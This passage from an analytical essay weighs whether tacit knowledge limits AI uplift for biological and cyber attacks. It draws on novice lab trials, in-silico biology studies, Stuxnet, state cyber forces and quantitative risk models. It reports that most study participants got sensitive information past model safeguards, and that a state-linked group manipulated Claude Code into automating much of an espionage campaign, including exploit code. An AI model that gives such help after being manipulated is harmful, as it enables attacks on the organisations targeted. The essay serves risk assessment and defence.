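Those few still had a lot of help. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and divided the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution that success in the trial doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a real project of this kind alone.

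### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

The results on individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge argument badly, even though the low completion rates might seem to confirm it. Growing cells requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult.

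Novices found assembling DNA much harder. A large part of the task was choosing the correct fragments and reagents, which is knowledge that can be written down. The AI models often suggested the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right materials about as often. AI seems to have failed to help with this task partly because its information was wrong, and a more accurate model could fix that without teaching any bench skill.

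Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, even if the person in it could not fully describe these things in words. The premise that such skills pass from colleague to colleague therefore looks too narrow.

Participants in the AI group may not have got all the help that AI could give. They sent 23 messages a day on average, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped to diagnose a failed experiment. As novices, they may also have been unable to recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. Over the eight weeks, they came to think that AI was helping them less, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped.

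### Larger gains at the computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had a technical background, mostly did one longer programming task each, either with or without AI.

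Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models came largely from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to give a correct answer, while those in the laboratory also had to recognise it as correct, carry it out properly and notice when something went wrong. But the ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 measure different things, and a large ratio is easier to reach when people without help rarely succeed.

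AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them, even on tasks that involved no manual work. Poor manual skill therefore can't fully explain the small gains in the laboratory.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a large gain in written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with it, which is 2.7 times the rate. The institute checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, so its scores have some connection to practice, but writing a feasible protocol is not the same as carrying it out.

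### Smaller laboratory studies

The same report says that in the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to an AI model. It gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who lacked AI. That comparison is essential because some novices would succeed without AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of novices with AI succeeded, but so did 55% of those without it.

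The institute also reports that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two for growing cells, but their interval was wide enough to include a fairly strong one. Even a clear relationship could have another cause, since persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory did have a comparison group, but only ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five people who had access to OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable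 to it about 26% of the time.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study was too small to yield statistically significant results. They think observing how people use AI matters more in such studies than testing for significance.

In an early version of the study, participants using a ChatGPT model that could process video and sound repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers no longer saw this problem after switching to o1 with a research mode, but participants then lost time searching through long answers. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that a protocol can be correct in the abstract and still fail when a novice can't turn it into actions with the equipment at hand.

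### No laboratory trial yet with 2026 models

No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the trial with mid-2025 models for evidence about laboratory work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do, partly because models and people's skill in using them will change.

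A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recommends running such trials about twice a year. The companies released four new frontier models while this one was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the co-author considers staff a greater obstacle than money, since a team of four worked on it for over a year. The next trial will have a baseline for how many novices succeed without AI. Experts disagreed about that number before 2025, which made any success rate with AI hard to interpret.

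Repeating the same trial would show whether more accurate models help novices assemble DNA, the core task on which AI helped least. The results would be less informative about trained biologists, who can already do much of the bench work and are better able to spot a wrong answer. The METR author expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new work.

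## Whether the tacit-knowledge argument applies to cyber attacks

Some scholars who study hacking by governments hold views similar to the tacit-knowledge argument about biological weapons. But their examples are mostly operations against one chosen target, and many attackers don't much care whom they hit.

### The three premises

Mu and colleagues' work on reproducing flaws supports the first premise, that published descriptions leave out necessary skills. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks finding a flaw is easier than knowing what an attack tool will run into on a target and how to cope with it. But Mu and colleagues' analysts wrote down most of what had been missing from the descriptions.

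The second premise, that people learn these skills through practice and from colleagues, looks right about practice. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that some of the best hackers learned partly by playing with computers as children, and that armed forces have trouble turning this into a course. Some forces expect operators to be ready after six weeks, while others have decided it takes at least a year. He adds that people forget skills they don't use. Colleagues seem less essential, since a child experimenting at home may have none.

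AI models also learn from practice, as the training experiments with CTF sessions showed, but anyone who copies a trained model gets its skills too, even if nobody can put them into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninventing a weapon doesn't apply here, because a model's skills last as long as somebody keeps a copy and the targets don't change too much.

The last premise, that nobody can attack without these skills, is false for a large class of attacks. Smeets says in the interview that one hacking course is enough for an untargeted operation, in which the attacker doesn't worry much about the exact effect or timing. He compares this to smashing the window of a parked car on a dark street and taking a handbag. A targeted operation is more like taking the bag from one particular car at 2 p.m. while somebody is driving it, which requires far more preparation.

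Even when an attack requires tacit skills, an AI agent may supply them, as seems to have happened when attackers used Claude Code and Codex to breach 14 companies.

### How the two fields compare

An attacker can often practise on a copy of the software before approaching the real target, so the table treats the two situations separately.

| | Laboratory biology | Attack on the attacker's own copy | Attack on a live organisation |
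|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Often days or weeks | Seconds or minutes | Seconds for an error message, but the attacker may never learn that someone noticed |
| Clarity of feedback | A failed experiment can have many causes | Good, because the attacker can read the logs and use a debugger | Often one vague message |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Days of work and some materials | A little computing time | It may alert the defenders |
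| Hands and materials | Essential | A computer | A computer, unless the attack also needs somebody on site |
| How far practice can be simulated | People can use harmless substitutes, but still have to work at the bench | Almost completely for ordinary software | Partly, since a copy lacks the organisation's own data, settings and staff |
| Can an AI agent act without a person? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, for much of the technical work |

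In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe early examples of AI designing experiments while people do the physical work. They think automated laboratories may eventually take over some of that work. For now, they recommend physical checkpoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because these are harder for coding agents to get around than digital safeguards. An attack on an ordinary company's software has no comparable checkpoint.

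### Stuxnet

The case for a lasting skill barrier in cyber attacks relies heavily on Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that attackers who want to sabotage machinery covertly must understand the physical process as well as the computers that control it. Engineers pass on much of this knowledge without writing it down, so attackers can't steal it from a computer and have to use human espionage, which is expensive and risky. She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the country's nuclear programme by less than three months.

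Other details support her account. According to Smeets, a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic collected information that the attackers used to install and update the program. The attackers also rebuilt part of the plant, using centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, to test their code. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters, Jon Lindsay cites a report that the US government authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure excludes the expertise and infrastructure the intelligence agencies already had. In an earlier study of Stuxnet, Lindsay concluded that the complexity of building such a weapon makes attacks harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally realise.

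Stuxnet is unusually close to the biological case because the attackers needed physical equipment, a replica to practise on and a person on site. It is good evidence about covert sabotage of unfamiliar machinery, but much weaker evidence about the theft of a payroll file. The engineers' knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense, since nobody had written it down but the attackers managed to collect it. Having to collect it made the operation expensive but did not prevent it, and Slayton herself warns that a determined attacker may be willing to pay.

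One case can't show how much such attacks normally cost. A reviewer of Slayton's work for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, calls Stuxnet a likely outlier but agrees with her that skilled people are important. Lindsay has since reinterpreted Stuxnet. The Hertie School's announcement of a talk by him describes the attack as one thread in two decades of covert campaigns and says that most studies wrongly treat it as a single event.

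Later attackers have also damaged infrastructure with more ordinary methods. In December 2016, the Russian group Sandworm caused a blackout in Ukraine. Smeets says it got past a substation's protection systems through a known flaw in Siemens equipment. But Sandworm had built its knowledge of Ukrainian power grids over several operations, and the podcast's host notes that the group failed when it attacked the grid again after the 2022 invasion.

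### Why states struggle to build cyber forces

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but relatively few have carried out operations that disrupt or damage anything. Smeets attributes the difficulty of such operations to five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important, and says a cyber force needs linguists, lawyers, strategists, analysts who know the target country, and somebody to register accounts, as well as hackers.

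Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), thinks that secret, unpatched flaws get too much attention. He said that persistence and focus will get attackers into any large network without using such flaws. If he is right, an attacker gains more from patience and knowledge of the target than from a rare exploit.

Many armed forces can't easily acquire this tacit knowledge. Some may operate only in wartime, so their staff have no real operations to learn from and may leave for other jobs. Russian units, by contrast, have learned from years of real attacks. Forces without that experience can practise on cyber ranges, but a range that costs a few million reproduces a real network only in a very limited way. The US Army is investing about a billion in its range.

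Skill only partly explains these struggles. Smeets asks how far law and organisation explain why states with cyber commands seldom use them, and a state that could carry out an attack may have forbidden it. According to a review of his book published by American University, states that face legal and political constraints tend to prefer operations against specific systems, which require detailed knowledge, special tools and care to limit collateral damage. A ransomware gang doesn't need legal approval and can choose whichever company is easiest to attack. The difficulties of a military command are therefore weak evidence of what a criminal with an agent could do.

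Slayton's argument about cost may even support the opposite conclusion. She says skilled labour accounts for most of the cost of attack and defence, and that whichever side manages complexity better has an advantage. If so, agents that do skilled work cheaply, as on the Zero Energy range, could greatly change the balance between attack and defence. But defenders can use such agents too, so her reasoning doesn't show which side would gain more.

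### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives a different explanation for why cyber operations disappoint governments. These operations depend on secrecy, because a victim who discovers one can delete the malicious program and repair the flaw it exploits. Attackers therefore have to trade off how quickly an operation takes effect, how severe and widespread its effects are, and how much control they have over those effects. Improving one tends to make the other two worse.

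Learning how a target works and writing code to exploit it can take months. Attackers who hurry make more mistakes and are more likely to reveal themselves. If their code spreads to more machines, more people can notice it. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet because it had spread far beyond Natanz. Maschmeyer tested his theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and concluded that the cases supported it.

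The trade-off between speed, intensity and control applies if everything else stays the same, but an attacker's skill can change. An agent that could learn a target in days instead of months might make an operation faster without making it clumsier. The operators would still face the trade-off, but they would have better options.

Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer overlooks several key factors in his low assessment of cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use these operations in many situations, but they become less effective as the goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that US Cyber Command has sacrificed speed for control and intensity, but often attributes this to the command's organisation, which was modelled on the NSA, rather than to a lack of skill or technology.

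Maschmeyer judges an operation's success by whether it serves a state's political goals, not by how much harm it does. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian hackers released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, spread around the world and even hit Russian organisations. The attackers had little control over it, yet it caused billions of dollars of damage. An attacker's lack of control is therefore weak evidence that the attacker poses little danger.

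### Learning by trial and error

The best reason to doubt that the need for tacit knowledge will protect computer systems is that failed attempts take so little time in software. Suppose an attacker can find an unwritten trick only by trial and error, and each try has a one in 200 chance of working. Success would take 200 tries on average. A person repeating a three-day laboratory procedure with the same odds, one at a time, would need 600 days. An agent that took ten minutes per try would need about 33 hours, and several agents could share the work.

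Smeets quotes Matthew Monte, who worked in US intelligence, to show that attacks take a lot of work. Monte says attackers spend time building infrastructure and then try thousands of approaches that fail. AI agents weaken this argument because they can do much of that work without a person. If the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis is right, agents also need less written advice when they get exact and immediate results.

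Failure costs more on a live network because somebody may notice it. Suppose each try works with probability *q*, and the defenders notice a try with probability *d*. If the tries are independent and being noticed ends the attack, the chance of succeeding by the time anyone notices is

*q* / (*q* + *d* − *qd*).

If each try has a one in 200 chance of success and a 1% chance of detection, the attacker succeeds before being detected about 33% of the time. If the attacker first makes most of the mistakes on a copy of the system and arrives with a method that works half the time, that chance rises to 99%. Defenders would therefore gain a lot by making their systems hard to copy, or by using different settings from those on the copy an attacker is likely to practise on.

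In the interview, Smeets seems to agree that practice is what matters. At the time, agents could solve only some CTF challenges. He expected that if AI could write code like a mid-level engineer, and had good data and somewhere to test and retest its work, it would allow operations on a scale "completely impossible today". The models that solved Zero Energy in 2026 worked much like this.

### What an agent may still lack

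The scholars of cyber conflict describe more than technical skill, and the rest may be harder for an agent to learn from practice.

Joyce's advice, as Smeets reports it, is to know the adversary's network better than its owners do. Most of this knowledge isn't tacit. A network's layout is easy to write down, and an agent with access can explore it, though exploring takes time and may attract attention. The British agency GCHQ, for example, worked its way deeper into the systems of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011. Knowledge that exists only in engineers' heads, as at Natanz, is harder for an agent to get, unless it can persuade the engineers to share it.

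**Judging the risk of detection** may be the hardest technical skill to learn by trial and error, because the feedback is poor. If nothing happens after a noisy scan, the defenders may have missed it, or they may be watching to see what the attacker does next. Simulated defenders like those of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could provide clearer feedback, but practice against them helps only to the extent that they behave like a real security team.

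Smeets points out that the United States could wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iranian policy. Deciding what would change that policy requires understanding how people in another country will react, which may be partly collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Choosing an aim is easier for a criminal who wants money.

A military operation has to be coordinated with other units and allies, and it has to comply with the law. An agent may reduce the number of hackers who need coordinating, but it can't give itself legal authority. Coordination hardly matters for a criminal working alone.

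The last two therefore limit governments much more than they limit criminals. Knowledge of one target also matters less to a criminal who can move on to another, as the FortiGate attacker did.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

A case from 2025 shows how attackers can divide the work between people and an agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

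According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the operation, from reconnaissance to preparing the stolen data. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Qasim (2025) reports that Claude also wrote exploit code and that the attackers breached a small number of organisations. People still decided whom to attack and manipulated Claude into helping.

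This division of work fits the distinction between technical skill and the choice of aims. If the agent's 80–90% share were measured in working time, and people's time were the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That would be a large change even if the agent were no better than a human hacker.

But the figure comes from Anthropic, and security researchers outside the company questioned it, partly because Anthropic had published few technical details that others could check. The figure also measures a share of the work without accounting for difficulty, and one human decision about which organisation to attack may matter more than hundreds of scans. The people behind the campaign probably had professional skills, so their results don't show what a novice could have done with the same agent.

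### Where skill enters a risk estimate

A skill barrier can affect how many people try to attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate these four quantities separately for nine kinds of attack. In simplified form, their models calculate

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

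The expected damage from cyber attacks depends on how many people attempt them as well as how often they succeed, and a trial that measures only how often novices succeed can't show how many more people would try. As a made-up example, suppose 100 skilled attackers each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If agents allow 400 novices to join them, also making five attempts each but succeeding only 0.5% of the time, the expected damage doubles to $20 million, even though the average success rate falls from 2% to 0.8%.

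Murray and colleagues also divide each attack into steps based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing the technical steps and then a 20% chance of avoiding detection for long enough. The attack has a 2% chance of succeeding overall. An agent that made the technical steps certain would raise that chance tenfold, but only to 20%, because any skill the agent still lacked would limit the attack's success.

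In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated more risk with the AI systems of the time than without AI. All four quantities contributed to the increases, and AI didn't consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. It seemed to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

These results rest more on judgement than on observation. For one scenario, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, so the effect of a skill barrier on how many people try is especially uncertain. Murray and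 colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The estimators also had to infer the effect of AI from scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of technical skill. A high score on Cybench is very weak evidence that a model would avoid detection. Tests against active defenders would give the estimators better evidence of that.
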